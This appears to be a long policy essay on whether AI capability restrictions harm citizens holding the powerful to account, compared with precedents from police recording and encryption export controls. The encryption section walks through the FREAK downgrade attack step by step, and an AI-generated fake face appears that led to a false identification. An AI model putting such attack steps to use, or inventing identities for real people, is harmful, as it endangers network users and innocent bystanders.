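Their warning about precedent has proved more accurate. Moussouris argued that any fix for Amazon's technique would make the model less useful to defenders, and the classifier that Anthropic added before Fable 5's return did have that effect. The classifier may or may not have blocked Hugging Face two weeks later, but Willison blames the continuing threat of export controls for much of the caution.

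People could sign the letter and still support some regulation. *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026), by AI Village, which helped draft the letter, accepts that states have a right to regulate companies. Expertise didn't guarantee a hearing either, and better access to the model would not have changed that. Anthropic had brought in an experienced bug hunter to help assess Amazon's concerns, and according to Axios the administration then portrayed that researcher as a "radical Democrat".

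### How an individual gets approved

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) now lets independent defenders apply for exemptions from some of these safeguards. Individuals can apply for the lowest tier, Defense Access, which covers analysing malware, responding to incidents and checking whether a suspected flaw is real. They need a paid account and a government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Nobody needs approval to review code or patch known flaws with the ordinary models.

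That is fairly easy for a volunteer who maintains a code library, but the programme is less suited to people who investigate spyware. Basic approval covers work on an applicant's own systems and independent research into flaws, while security work for customers needs a second approval. A charity that checks journalists' phones for spyware might well need both. Only organisations can apply for the tier that allows exploit development, and a small testing firm without other credentials must have been registered for a year and employ at least two certified testers. A researcher who uses a pseudonym to stay safe from a government may be unwilling to hand over a passport.

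Organisations can also get better privacy terms than individuals. Anthropic normally requires everyone in the programme to let it retain their data. Organisations that already have a retention exemption for Fable or Mythos can avoid this for internal work, and Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control. This supports the critics' claim that restrictions affect the public more, though members of the public can at least join this programme.

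### Uses aimed at the powerful

Most ways of checking a government or a company don't involve hacking. The evidence that AI helps with them is mostly anecdotal, and some of the better examples involved fairly simple tools.

*Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, an essay in the Journal of Democracy, makes the activists' case for these models. Its author, Alex Gladstein, works with the Human Rights Foundation, a charity that supports dissidents. In the past year the foundation has given AI assistants to dozens of activists, including Srdja Popovic from Serbia and Leopoldo López from Venezuela. Activists have used AI to build apps for the families of jailed dissidents, tools for organising protests more securely, and ways to communicate when the internet goes down. Gladstein also worries that the ruling party might intercept election monitors' plans. The essay is advocacy, and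 it describes what activists built more than what changed as a result. Its opening scene, in which a dissident plans a protest overnight with a model on her laptop, is imaginary.

Journalists searched huge sets of documents long before chatbots existed. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists used text recognition and search software to go through the 11.5 million leaked files behind the Panama Papers, published in 2016. The Invisible Institute, a small non-profit newsroom in Chicago, trained its own machine-learning tool to sort thousands of police misconduct files for an investigation that won a Pulitzer Prize in 2024. A current model could probably sort those files with much less preparation, which would help a group without a programmer, but neither investigation needed a frontier model.

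Public defenders, who represent people unable to afford a lawyer, may receive more body-camera footage than they have time to watch. JusticeText, an American start-up, sells them software that transcribes recordings so they can be searched. Whisper, a speech model that OpenAI released with open weights in 2022, can transcribe audio on an ordinary laptop. Whisper's errors are a bigger problem than access to it. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) found that the model invented phrases or whole sentences in about 1% of the recordings tested, so a lawyer still has to check every important passage against the footage.

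People who are denied an insurance claim often lose because they never appeal. KFF, an American health-policy research group, found that people with plans from HealthCare.gov appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims in 2023, and that insurers upheld 56% of the appealed denials. Those who appealed probably had stronger cases than most, but many others might have won too. Fight Health Insurance, a free tool by the programmer Holden Karau, drafts appeal letters. Ordinary models can help with the similar work of challenging a refused benefit, but courts have penalised people for citing cases that a model made up.

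AI's record is worst in identifying unnamed officers. In 2025 Politico reported that volunteers led by the activist Dominick Skinner had named at least twenty masked American immigration officers, partly by having AI guess the hidden part of a face and then running the image through a face-search site. The guessed face can easily match the wrong person. After an immigration officer shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis in January 2026, people asked Grok to show the officer without a mask, and the invented face spread online with the name of an uninvolved person. Reporters found the officer's real name through court records.

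| Use | Would a hosted model serve? | Do current restrictions touch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Planning protests or election monitoring | Yes for the work itself, but the provider can see the plans | Rarely, unless it involves security tools. Some users can't get an account |
| Searching large document sets | Yes for public records. Leaked files could expose a source | Rarely, unless the files contain hacking material |
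| Reviewing police footage | Yes, if the lawyer can keep the client's material confidential | Hardly at all |
| Contesting a benefit or insurance decision | Yes, and often a free one | Hardly at all |
| Identifying unnamed officers | Mostly no, because leading providers have told their models not to name people from their faces | Yes, but through privacy rules |

The table largely supports the defenders of restriction. Developers have mainly restricted help with hacking and biology, and a person appealing a refused benefit can use the same public model as a bank. That model is also far more useful to someone with an old phone than a downloadable model that needs a server to run. Even the refusal to recognise faces protects citizens, since police and employers could use face recognition to identify protesters.

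The exceptions are cases where the state or a company acts through computers. A reporter with leaked files from a spyware maker may need a model to explain the attack code in them. Opus and Fable refused a similar request from Hugging Face. An election monitor who wants to test voting software for flaws could also be refused. Many citizens depend on this work even though few do it themselves.

### What a provider can see and cut off

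Critics' second answer is that a hosted model leaves a record with the provider, even when no safeguard blocks the use. Gladstein points out that governments can demand this record and that spies or dishonest employees can steal it. OpenAI publishes reports on the government requests it receives. Providers may also be unable to keep a promise to delete conversations. In 2025, after The New York Times and other publishers sued OpenAI over copyright, an American court ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including ones that users had deleted. The order covered people who had no part in the dispute.

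Gladstein's suggestion that a query could go straight to the authorities probably overstates the danger. A government usually has to know whose records it wants and then get the company to hand them over, and an American company has little reason to do that for the Iranian government. The danger is greater in a country such as India, where these companies want to keep doing business. Americans investigating their own government also face it, because that government has legal power over the providers and, since June, considerable influence over what they may release.

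A provider can also cut off someone who has done nothing wrong, as the June directive required for every foreign national. OpenAI and Anthropic have long left Iran and China off their lists of supported countries, so a dissident there may be unable to open an account. Others are excluded because they lack money or access to banking. Gladstein says that closed models generally require a card from a trusted bank, which shuts out billions of people. The claim is too broad, because ChatGPT has a free version, but it applies to the more capable paid models and to Anthropic's verification programme.

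A downloaded model avoids all of these problems, but it doesn't protect a laptop that the police seize or infect with spyware. Gladstein also concedes that models small enough for a phone are too weak to run the assistants activists need, and few activists own the hardware for larger ones.

Activists could rent a large open-weight model from a host in another country. This would make it harder for their own government to get the records, but the host could still read them. For many activists, the practical choice may be to use a weak local model, or paper, for names and meeting places, and a hosted model for writing leaflets.

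## What does citizen recording of police show?

Filming the police is the best-documented example of ordinary people using a cheap tool to check the state. Officials have repeatedly tried to limit it, so critics of AI restrictions can cite it as a precedent, backed by decades of cases, court rulings and some data.

A recording of police leads to accountability only if someone publishes it, somebody with legal authority then investigates, and a court or an employer imposes a sanction. The recording usually also has to contradict what officials said. A bystander with a phone can record and publish alone, but depends on institutions to investigate and impose sanctions.

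### Rodney King and George Floyd

In 1991, George Holliday videotaped Los Angeles police officers beating Rodney King. The Christopher Commission, which examined the city's police that year, thought that without the tape the department might have rejected the complaint, because it would have been the officers' word against that of King and his passengers. A police log had described King's injuries as minor cuts from the asphalt, although he had broken bones. The commission reported that when Holliday first called the local station, the desk officer asked him nothing about what he had seen. When King's brother went there to complain, the sergeant did not fill in the complaint form. Holliday then took the tape to a television station.

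The process failed at the first trial, where defence lawyers played the tape frame by frame and tried to justify each blow. In 1993, a federal jury saw the same tape and convicted two of the officers.

A bystander's video of George Floyd's death showed what the police statement had left out. On May 25, 2020, the Minneapolis police announced his death under the heading "Man Dies After Medical Incident During Police Interaction". Their statement said that he resisted officers, seemed to be in medical distress once handcuffed, and received an ambulance, and that nobody had used a weapon. It did not mention that Officer Derek Chauvin had knelt on Floyd's neck, for nine minutes and twenty-nine seconds by the prosecution's later count. Darnella Frazier, a seventeen-year-old, filmed much of this from the pavement and posted the video that night.

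The police department dismissed four officers the next day. A jury convicted Chauvin of murder in 2021, and the other three also went to prison. The department had its own footage from the start and said in its statement that body cameras were running, but the public saw none of that footage for weeks. Without Frazier's video, the official statement might have stood for at least that long.

Floyd's case is unusual. Chauvin's is the only murder conviction of a police officer to survive appeal in Minnesota's modern history, according to the Minnesota Star Tribune's *Does Mary Moriarty have a path to prosecute ICE agent?*

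### Three shootings in Minneapolis

In January 2026, federal immigration agents shot three people in Minneapolis during Operation Metro Surge, which at its peak brought about 3,000 officers to the area. Renée Good and Alex Pretti, both American citizens, died, and Julio Sosa-Celis, a Venezuelan, survived.

Pretti was filming agents with his phone on January 24 when they pepper-sprayed him and wrestled him to the ground. Kristi Noem, then head of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), said he had approached officers with a pistol and resisted when they tried to disarm him. By the next day, WUTC's *Videos refute DHS account of fatal shooting in Minneapolis* (2026) had reported that several bystander videos showed he had never drawn a weapon. ABC News' *Alex Pretti's parents seek answers from federal government* (2026) describes footage in which an officer takes away Pretti's gun, which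 he had a permit to carry, before agents fire about ten shots. Within the week, a preliminary government review had also contradicted the administration's first account, according to Bustillo's *Internal review contradicts White House narrative of Pretti's death* (2026).

Bystanders had discredited the official story within a day or so, much as Frazier did, but no sanction followed. ABC News reported on October 27 that nobody had been charged, and the Justice Department told the network that the timing was normal for such an investigation. Noem lost her post in March, days after a Senate hearing that covered the shooting, but President Trump gave her another job. It is unclear how much the videos had to do with her losing the post.

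Good's partner was filming on January 7 when Jonathan Ross, an Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agent, shot Good in her car. Newsweek's *Race against clock to serve ice agent in Renée good killing* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security still says Good "weaponized her vehicle" and Ross fired in self-defence, while her family says she was driving away from him. Ross appears to have filmed the encounter too. The Advocate described his video as sharply contradicting the government's account, but Vice President JD Vance shared the same video as proof that Ross had been in danger.

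The more serious obstacle was access to evidence. A timeline from the local prosecutor, the Hennepin County Attorney's Office (2026), shows that the FBI agreed to a joint investigation with the state, but the federal government cancelled it the same day. State investigators were already waiting to join the interviews with the officers. After Pretti's death, federal agents physically kept state investigators away from the scene. ICE refused the prosecutor's formal request for evidence about Good, and the county and the state sued in March.

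They finally obtained the evidence in July, including body-camera footage, officers' statements and Good's car (KAXE, 2026). The Miami Herald reported that a lawyer for her family had said the car was sitting shrink-wrapped and unexamined in FBI storage. By late April, Ross had moved to another state and was still working for ICE (Edwards, 2026, *ICE Agent Who Killed Renee Good Is Back On Duty*). The criminal investigations were "far from over" on October 1 (Blume, 2026, *Minneapolis ICE shootings*), the day Good's family sued Ross and six current or former officials.

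The shooting of Sosa-Celis on January 14 got furthest, although no bystander's video played a part. The agent, Christian Castro, said that three men had beaten him with a broom and a snow shovel for about three minutes and that he had fired while lying on his back. Some news reports repeated his account as fact. An Associated Press story on the PBS website, published after Pretti's death, said the officer had shot a man "after being attacked with a shovel and broom handle".

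A city traffic camera had recorded something different. According to the later indictment, the scuffle lasted about eleven seconds and Castro was standing when he shot through the front door of a house (Sahan Journal, 2026). Federal prosecutors had charged Sosa-Celis and another man with assault but dropped the case in February. The county charged Castro with assault in May, and in September he pleaded not guilty to six federal counts of making false statements. But *ICE officer pleads not guilty to lying about shooting* (Gonzalez and Richer, 2026) reported that the governor of Texas had refused to sign an immediate extradition warrant, and that the Justice Department had fired a prosecutor who accused his superiors of blocking more serious charges.

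| Case | Who recorded it | First official account | Who investigated | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King, 1991 | A bystander | Minor injuries | State and federal prosecutors, and a commission | Two officers imprisoned after a second trial |
| Floyd, 2020 | Bystanders and police body cameras | A "medical incident" | State and federal prosecutors | Four officers imprisoned |
| Good, 2026 | Her partner, others nearby and apparently the agent | She used her car as a weapon | The state, which had to wait six months for federal evidence | The agent kept his job, and the family has sued |
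| Sosa-Celis, 2026 | A city camera | He and others beat the agent | State and federal prosecutors | The agent faces state and federal charges |
| Pretti, 2026 | Several bystanders | He approached agents with a pistol | Federal and state investigators separately | No charges by late October |

One plausible explanation for these outcomes is that the government had prosecuted Sosa-Celis, so it had to defend its account in court. It never had to prove anything against Good or Pretti, because they were dead. Recording quality does not explain the outcomes, since the Pretti videos were clear and came from several angles, while the traffic camera was some distance away.

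A shooting that took seconds is also legally harder to prosecute than kneeling on someone for nine minutes. The Marshall Project (2026) notes that Minnesota has no crime of excessive force, so prosecutors usually have to charge murder, manslaughter or reckless endangerment, and that it was unclear how they should judge a federal agent's claim of self-defence. In some cases, therefore, the law may have been applied correctly even though no one was punished. But for six months the state could not determine whether that was so, because the agents' employer had the evidence.

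These cases support the premise, held by critics of AI restrictions, that a capability in public hands can matter. Without the bystanders' videos, people would have had little but Noem's word about Pretti. The cases also suggest a limit, because a better tool for analysing video would not have given state investigators access to the evidence the FBI held.

### Is there a right to film?

In October 2007, Simon Glik saw three Boston police officers arresting a young man in a public park. He thought they were using too much force, so he stood about ten feet away and filmed them on his phone. When he confirmed that the phone recorded sound, an officer arrested him under the state's wiretap law, which bans secret recording. A local court threw out the charge because Glik had filmed openly. He then sued the officers for violating his rights.

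In *Glik v. Cunniffe*, the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the First Amendment protects filming police at work in public (Lipez, 2011). Boston later paid Glik $170,000. Lipez also wrote that this protection "cannot turn on professional credentials or status", since a bystander with a phone is now as likely as a reporter to break a story. AI companies' vetting schemes do nearly the opposite, giving the fullest access to people with the right employer.

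Illinois had a much harsher wiretap law, which made it a serious felony to record an officer's voice without consent, even in the open. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) challenged the law before any of its staff were prosecuted, and in *ACLU v. Alvarez* (2012) the Seventh Circuit found it probably unconstitutional. The court reasoned that a right to publish recordings means little if the state can punish people for making them.

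In Philadelphia, an officer pinned a woman against a pillar to stop her filming a protester's arrest. Another officer arrested Richard Fields, who had photographed police breaking up a party, and searched his phone. Both incidents happened even though the police department's own policy already recognised a right to film, according to Justia's *Fields v. City of Philadelphia* (2017). The trial judge dismissed their free-speech claims because they had not been criticising the police while recording. The Third Circuit (2017) reversed, holding that people may record police without expressing any opinion.

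But the officers themselves paid nothing. Under qualified immunity, officials do not owe damages unless the right they violated was already "clearly established", and the court thought this one had not been. In *Irizarry v. Yehia* (2022), a YouTube journalist said that an officer had blocked his view of a traffic stop in 2019, shone a bright torch into his camera and driven a police car at him. The Tenth Circuit held that the right was clearly established by then, because six other appeals courts had recognised it. In 2021, the same court had granted immunity to officers accused of threatening a man over a video he made in 2014, when fewer courts had ruled.

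The Supreme Court has never decided the question, and none of these seven courts covers Minnesota. On January 16, 2026, between the killings of Good and Pretti, a federal judge there ordered agents not to retaliate against peaceful protesters and observers. The region's appeals court suspended the order within days. Even a settled right usually helps people only afterwards, because nobody filming an arrest can get a ruling on the spot. Glik waited almost four years for his.

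### Orders to stand back

All these courts allow reasonable limits on the time, place and manner of filming. Several states have recently tried to use that exception to keep people at a distance from the police.

| State | What the law forbids | What happened in court |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona (2022) | Recording police activity within 8 feet after a warning | A federal judge blocked it before it took effect, and permanently in 2023 |
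| Indiana (2023) | Coming within 25 feet after an order to stop | One federal judge upheld it in January 2024. Another blocked it that September for being too vague, and the Seventh Circuit kept the block in place in 2025 |
| Louisiana (2024) | Coming within 25 feet after an order to stop or retreat | A federal judge blocked it in January 2025 |
| Florida (2024) | Coming within 25 feet after a warning, with intent to obstruct, threaten or harass | It took effect in January 2025 |

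Arizona's law was the easiest to attack because it singled out recording. The Indiana and Louisiana laws apply to anyone who comes near, with or without a camera, and their supporters can fairly say that officers making an arrest should not have to watch a crowd behind them. But these laws let an officer order someone back without giving a reason. Under a 25-foot rule, the officers could have lawfully ordered Glik back, even though he was ten feet away and interfering with nobody. Florida's law is better designed because it requires bad intent, although the officer being filmed still makes the first judgment of that intent.

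Phones can film from 25 feet, so a rule that keeps people that far from police does not stop all recording. But the distance makes speech harder to hear and a parked car more likely to block the view. EFF, a digital-rights group, wants courts to apply their strictest test to many limits on recording, whereas the Tenth Circuit asked only whether a limit was reasonable.

Federal officials have described filming itself as a threat. In July 2025 Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem said that violence against agents included "videotaping them where they're at" during operations. The Justice Department had told a court in 2012 that the Constitution protects recording police, and appeals courts have since agreed. DHS cited a rise of more than 1,000% in assaults on ICE officers as evidence of the danger. Colorado Public Radio checked federal court records that autumn and found about 25% more assault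 charges than a year earlier. Not every assault leads to a charge, and neither figure measures harm caused by filming.

### What filming costs

Some of the danger to officers and their families is real. In 2025 federal prosecutors charged three women who had allegedly followed an ICE agent home from work in Los Angeles, livestreamed the journey and published his address. An officer's family has no part in an arrest, and a crowd outside their home doesn't hold the officer to account. Prosecutors based their case on the women following the agent and publishing his address, so officials could deal with this harm without treating everyone who films an arrest as a threat.

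People other than the police also appear in these recordings. Judge Richard Posner dissented in *Alvarez* partly because victims and witnesses may not want a stranger recording what they tell an officer. *A First Amendment right to record the police* quotes a passage in which the Third Circuit accepted that filming a conversation with a confidential informant might endanger a life. Neither problem arose in the cases before those courts, but livestreaming makes both hard to prevent because nobody can blur a face before the audience sees it.

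A genuine recording can mislead. Many broadcasts of the Holliday tape left out a few blurred seconds near the start, in which King gets up and runs in an officer's direction. Lou Cannon, in *Official Negligence* (1997), argued that this cut left the public unprepared for the acquittals by a jury that had seen the whole tape. Frazier's video also began after the struggle to get Floyd into a police car. The missing part did not excuse what followed, but viewers needed the police body-camera footage to judge that for themselves. FactCheck.org's *Video Analyses at Odds with DHS Statements on Minneapolis Shooting* (2026) warned that more information about Pretti's death was still to come.

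Altered images are a newer problem. Senator Dick Durbin displayed a still of the Pretti shooting in the Senate before his staff realised that someone had edited it, apparently using AI to sharpen it. The edited image showed an agent without a head. People have also used AI to generate faces for masked officers, which has led to false names spreading. Such errors harm innocent people and give officials a reason to dismiss real footage.

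The harms of citizen recording are easier to accept than those of some AI capabilities. A malicious person with a camera can endanger a family but cannot start an epidemic. Citizen recording is therefore most useful as a precedent for AI tools whose misuse would do limited harm, such as those that search or compare documents.

### What the studies measured

New York's Civilian Complaint Review Board, a city agency, investigates complaints against the police. Its *Strengthening Accountability* (2020) compares cases with and without video between May 2017 and June 2019. The board reached a clear finding on 76% of the allegations it fully investigated when it had body-camera footage, compared with 39% when it had no video of any kind.

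A clear finding means that investigators could tell whether the event happened and whether the officer broke the rules, so footage clears some officers and incriminates others. The board did not choose at random which encounters had cameras, and patrol officers got them before specialist units, so part of the gap may reflect different kinds of cases. A clear finding against an officer does not guarantee a sanction, because New York's police commissioner has the final say on discipline.

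A trial in Washington, DC, provides stronger evidence on a different question, whether body-worn cameras change how officers behave. *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras* (Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock, 2019) describes how the researchers worked with the city to assign cameras by lottery to 1,189 of 2,224 officers. They followed officers with and without cameras for at least seven months and found no detectable difference in the use of force or in complaints from the public.

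The Washington result was a surprise because an earlier trial in Rialto, a small city in California, had found about half as much force on shifts with cameras as on shifts without them (Ariel, Farrar and Sutherland, 2015). The Rialto trial included only 54 front-line officers. The Washington study was large enough that it would very probably have found an effect of that size.

The study could have missed a smaller effect, or one that reached officers both with and without cameras. Officers without cameras often worked beside colleagues who had them, and both groups faced bystanders' phones. Officers also reported their own use of force, so if cameras made them report it more honestly, recorded force could have stayed level while actual force fell.

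The two studies are compatible, since cameras may do little to restrain an officer during an arrest and still help an investigator work out later what happened. In New York's figures, video seems to help investigations a great deal, while police cameras in Washington had no visible deterrent effect.

Neither study tested whether it matters who controls the footage, because police owned the cameras in both. The nearest evidence is an analysis of ten trials by Ariel and colleagues (2016). Police use of force fell by 37% where officers followed the rule to record throughout an encounter and tell people about it. It rose by 71% where officers decided for themselves when to record. The researchers did not assign this difference at random, and officers may switch a camera on because an encounter is turning violent. But the pattern is consistent with a camera restraining people less when they can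 choose what it records.

Nobody has run a comparable trial of bystanders' phones, and it is hard to see how anyone could, since researchers cannot randomly choose who will be present when an arrest goes wrong. The known cases are also a biased sample, because videos that show nothing unusual rarely make the news and beatings that nobody films leave no video to count. So nobody can say how often filming leads to a sanction or how much misconduct it prevents.

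The case evidence is clearer on who controls the recordings. In Minneapolis, the federal government withheld body-camera footage from state investigators for months, but it could not withhold what bystanders had already published. New York's civilian review board could legally investigate but depended on the police to send it recordings, and by 2020 hundreds of its requests were pending. An approved auditor of an AI company could likewise be limited to examining what the company hands over.

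## What do controls on encryption show?

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. On an end-to-end encrypted service such as Signal or WhatsApp, only the sender's and recipient's devices have the keys, so the company cannot read the messages it carries. This lets a journalist protect a source from a hostile government or a dishonest employee at the phone company. It also obstructs a detective with a valid warrant, because the company has nothing readable to hand over. Governments have tried for decades to preserve this protection while securing access to messages for themselves.

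### Ciphers as munitions

During the Cold War the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, so exporting it required the same kind of licence as exporting arms. This made some sense when armies and embassies were the main users. By the early 1990s, companies were building encryption into ordinary software and wanted to sell it abroad.

In 1992 the government agreed to quickly approve programs for export if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for computers to try them all, and each extra bit doubles the work. In August 1995 the French computer scientist Damien Doligez broke a single transaction encrypted by the export version of Netscape, then the leading web browser. He needed eight days, about 120 workstations and two larger machines, but an intelligence agency could presumably have done it much faster. The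 American version used 128-bit keys, which were too long to break this way, but it was so much trouble to download that many Americans used the export version too.

The rules were also hard to enforce. In 1991 the American programmer Philip Zimmermann gave away PGP, a program that encrypted email with long keys, and copies soon spread abroad. Federal investigators spent about three years considering whether he had illegally exported a munition, then closed the case in January 1996 without charging him. During the investigation, MIT Press published PGP's code as a book, because the rules did not cover printed matter. European volunteers later scanned more than 6,000 printed pages of a newer version and legally rebuilt the program outside the United States.

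Phil Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department for permission to export Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* and then a disk containing code printed in the book. The department allowed the book but refused the disk, although anyone abroad could buy the book and type in the code.

### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip as a compromise. The chip would encrypt phone calls with a strong cipher from the NSA, and two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key. Police with legal authority could obtain both halves and listen to the calls.

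Each chip sent an extra block of data that let police identify the chip and recover the key for the call. The receiving chip tested the block against a 16-bit checksum and refused to decrypt the call if the test failed. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that the checksum was too short. It had only 65,536 possible values, so a user who tested random blocks on their own chip would find one that passed after about that many tries. The other party's chip would accept the false block, but police would find no usable key in it.

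On a prototype, the search took less than an hour on average, which was too slow for most phone calls but practical for email. The flaw would have helped skilled users evade wiretaps, while ordinary customers remained exposed to them. Clipper was also voluntary, so anyone worried about the police could use PGP instead. Few people bought the phones, and the scheme was effectively over by 1996.

### The Bernstein case and the end of most controls

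As a graduate student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program he had written and a paper explaining it. The government told him he would have to register as an arms dealer and get a licence. He sued in 1995, and the following year Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled that the First Amendment protects source code, the text in which people write programs. In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled, two to one, that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional restraint on publication.

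That opinion has no force as precedent, though people still cite it as if it had settled the matter. In September 1999 the court withdrew it and agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel. The government then relaxed the rules, the rehearing never took place, and a judge dismissed what remained of the case in 2003. The surviving appeals ruling is *Junger v. Daley*, from April 2000. In that case a different court, the Sixth Circuit, held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it sent the case back to a lower court without deciding whether the rules were lawful.

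The government had been loosening the controls for several years by then.

| From about | What American companies could export without an individual licence |
|---|---|
| 1992 | Programs with 40-bit keys, after a quick review |
| 1997 | 56-bit keys, if the company promised to build in a way for authorities to recover them, and stronger encryption for banks |
| 1999 | 56-bit keys without that promise, and stronger encryption for insurers, healthcare organisations and online merchants in approved countries |
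| 2000 | Keys of any length for most customers outside government, after a review. Anyone could publish source code after notifying the government |

In the middle stages, the controls made an exception for banks. An export browser used weak encryption by default but switched to 128-bit keys when it reached a site with a special certificate, which only approved financial organisations could get. So a customer in Paris could have strong protection for a bank transfer but almost none for an email to a lawyer.

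Software companies had lobbied hard to relax the controls because they were losing sales to foreign rivals. The controls had also become much harder to justify. In 1998 EFF built a machine for under $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in less than three days. In 1996 a committee of the National Research Council, most of whose members had received classified briefings, had concluded that the benefits of wider encryption outweighed the drawbacks. The Bernstein case added pressure, but it is hard to say how much.

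### How export-grade ciphers weakened websites in 2015

Many programs kept the weak ciphers long after 2000 so they could still communicate with old export versions. Browsers and websites agree on a cipher at the start of each connection, which let attackers make them choose a weak one.

FREAK, which researchers disclosed on March 3, 2015, worked like this:

1. A browser asked a website for normal encryption.
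2. An attacker on the network between them changed the request to ask for the export version.
3. The website replied with a temporary 512-bit key, the longest of its type that the old rules allowed.
4. Because of a bug, the browser accepted this key although it had not asked for it.
5. The attacker worked out the private half of the key and could then read and alter the connection.

The last step cost about $100 in rented computing and took roughly seven hours. Many servers used the same temporary key for a long time, so an attacker could do the work once and reuse the result. The researchers estimated that the attack could work against 9.6% of the million most popular websites and 36.7% of all web servers with certificates that browsers trusted.

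One exposed server put a live election at risk. The Australian state of New South Wales let people vote online that month, and its voting site loaded code from an outside analytics server that still accepted export-grade keys. According to *The New South Wales iVote System* (2015), an attacker in the right place on the network could have used FREAK against that server to compromise the voting system. FREAK was disclosed less than two weeks before voting began. The researchers demonstrated the weakness but did not find that anyone had changed a vote.

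Logjam, disclosed in May 2015, exploited a different way of agreeing on keys, in which both sides calculate with the same large prime number. Most of an attacker's work depends only on the prime, and thousands of websites shared one. Researchers needed about a week to prepare for a common 512-bit prime and then about a minute to break each connection. *The problem of popular primes* (2016) repeats their estimate that 8.4% of the top million websites were vulnerable because they supported 512-bit primes. It also gives 37.1% as the share vulnerable to an attacker able to break the most common 1024-bit prime, but those longer primes did not result from the export rules.

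The rules were one cause among several. Browser makers had written the bug that made FREAK possible, and website operators had fifteen years to switch off the old ciphers, though some took even longer. *An Empirical Analysis of HTTPS Configuration Security* (2021) found insecure ciphers on 29% of the sites that received its lowest grade, and export-grade ciphers were common among them. Most of the people at risk did not know which cipher their browser had chosen, and they included Americans, whom the export rules were never meant to affect.

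### Salt Typhoon and the wiretap systems

Since 1994, American law has required phone companies to build networks in which police can carry out court-ordered wiretaps. Thirty years later, American officials disclosed that a Chinese state hacking group known as Salt Typhoon had broken into several of these companies and, in some cases, reached their wiretap systems. The FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said in November 2024 that the intruders had stolen call records, copied information that police had requested under court orders, and intercepted some private communications, mostly of people in government or politics. The copied information could show a foreign intelligence service which of its agents the Americans were watching.

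On a press call in December 2024, CISA officials recommended encrypted messaging to the public, and the agency's written guidance that month told senior officials and politicians to use only end-to-end encryption. An FBI official on the call more cautiously recommended "responsibly managed encryption", the bureau's term for encryption that a provider can undo when it receives a warrant. CISA was nonetheless recommending products that another part of the US government had criticised for a decade.

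The intrusion is weaker evidence against wiretap systems than people often claim. Security agencies from several countries reported in 2025 that the group had exploited known flaws in routers and other network equipment, so it could probably have stolen a lot without any wiretap system. Clearer evidence comes from 2004 and 2005, when unknown intruders secretly turned on interception functions built into Vodafone Greece's telephone exchanges and tapped about a hundred phones, including the prime minister's.

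### The case for control

Investigators do lose evidence to encryption. In May 2015, two men attacked an exhibition in Garland, Texas. James Comey, then director of the FBI, told the Senate that one attacker had exchanged 109 messages with a terrorist overseas that morning, and that the bureau could not read any of them. A month earlier, Brittney Mills, who was eight months pregnant, was murdered at her home in Louisiana. Her family said she kept a diary on her iPhone, but the police could not unlock the phone.

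Child sexual abuse is probably the strongest argument for controlling encryption, because companies find much of the evidence by scanning unencrypted messages and files. After Meta began encrypting Messenger by default, the American clearing house for reports of this abuse recorded about seven million fewer incidents in 2024 than in 2023 and attributed much of the drop to encryption. Some of the missing reports would have led police to a child, though many would have concerned copies of the same old images.

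The numbers can be unreliable, though. The EPP Group, the largest group in the European Parliament, campaigned to restore EU scanning rules that had lapsed in April 2026. It claimed that the lapse meant up to 55,000 missed reports a day, and that platforms' reports had prompted four out of five investigations. But 55,000 reports a day would be about 20 million a year, roughly as many as the American clearing house received from the entire world in 2024.

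The FBI made a similar mistake with locked phones. It repeatedly said that it could not open nearly 7,800 devices in the 2017 fiscal year, even with legal authority. In May 2018 The Washington Post reported that the bureau had counted many devices more than once, and that the true figure was probably between 1,000 and 2,000. The lower figure still represents a lot of investigations, but the problem was much smaller than Congress had heard.

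The FBI turned out not to need the help it demanded in its best-known dispute over encryption. In February 2016 it obtained an order for Apple to write software that would help unlock the phone of one of two attackers who had killed fourteen people in San Bernardino, California. The next month an outside company found a way in, and the government dropped the case. The Justice Department's inspector general later found that the FBI had not consulted all its own specialists and contractors before going to court.

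### EncroChat and Sky ECC

European police have also defeated encryption without requiring anyone to weaken it for the public. EncroChat sold modified phones with encrypted messaging for about €1,500 per six-month subscription and had around 60,000 users, many of them in organised crime. In 2020 French police, working with the Dutch, got into its servers and installed malware on the phones to copy messages before they were encrypted or after they were decrypted. By June 2023 Europol, the EU's police agency, had counted 6,558 arrests and more than 7,000 years of prison sentences. British police said the messages had helped them avert over 200 threats to life.

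Sky ECC was a larger rival. Belgian, Dutch and French police broke into its system and were reading messages live by February 2021. They carried out mass raids the next month, and a trial in Brussels ended in 2024 with more than a hundred convictions.

These operations did not affect WhatsApp users, but they were still broad. The police copied messages from EncroChat's whole user base without first identifying suspects. French investigators believed that more than 90% of the users were criminals, but that could still leave several thousand who were not. France also kept the technique secret, so defendants could not fully test the evidence. In 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that judges must exclude such evidence if a defendant cannot effectively challenge it and it is likely to decide the case.

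Police can justify this much work when they expect thousands of arrests, but they cannot repeat it for every murder victim's phone. A company that makes phones for criminals is also an unusually convenient target. Hacking therefore solves only part of the problem that investigators complain about.

### The British orders to Apple

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act lets the home secretary give a company a technical capability notice, which can require the company to keep the ability to hand over readable data. The notice to Apple concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that keeps the keys to a user's iCloud backups, photos and files on the user's own devices. Apple withdrew the setting for British users in February 2025.

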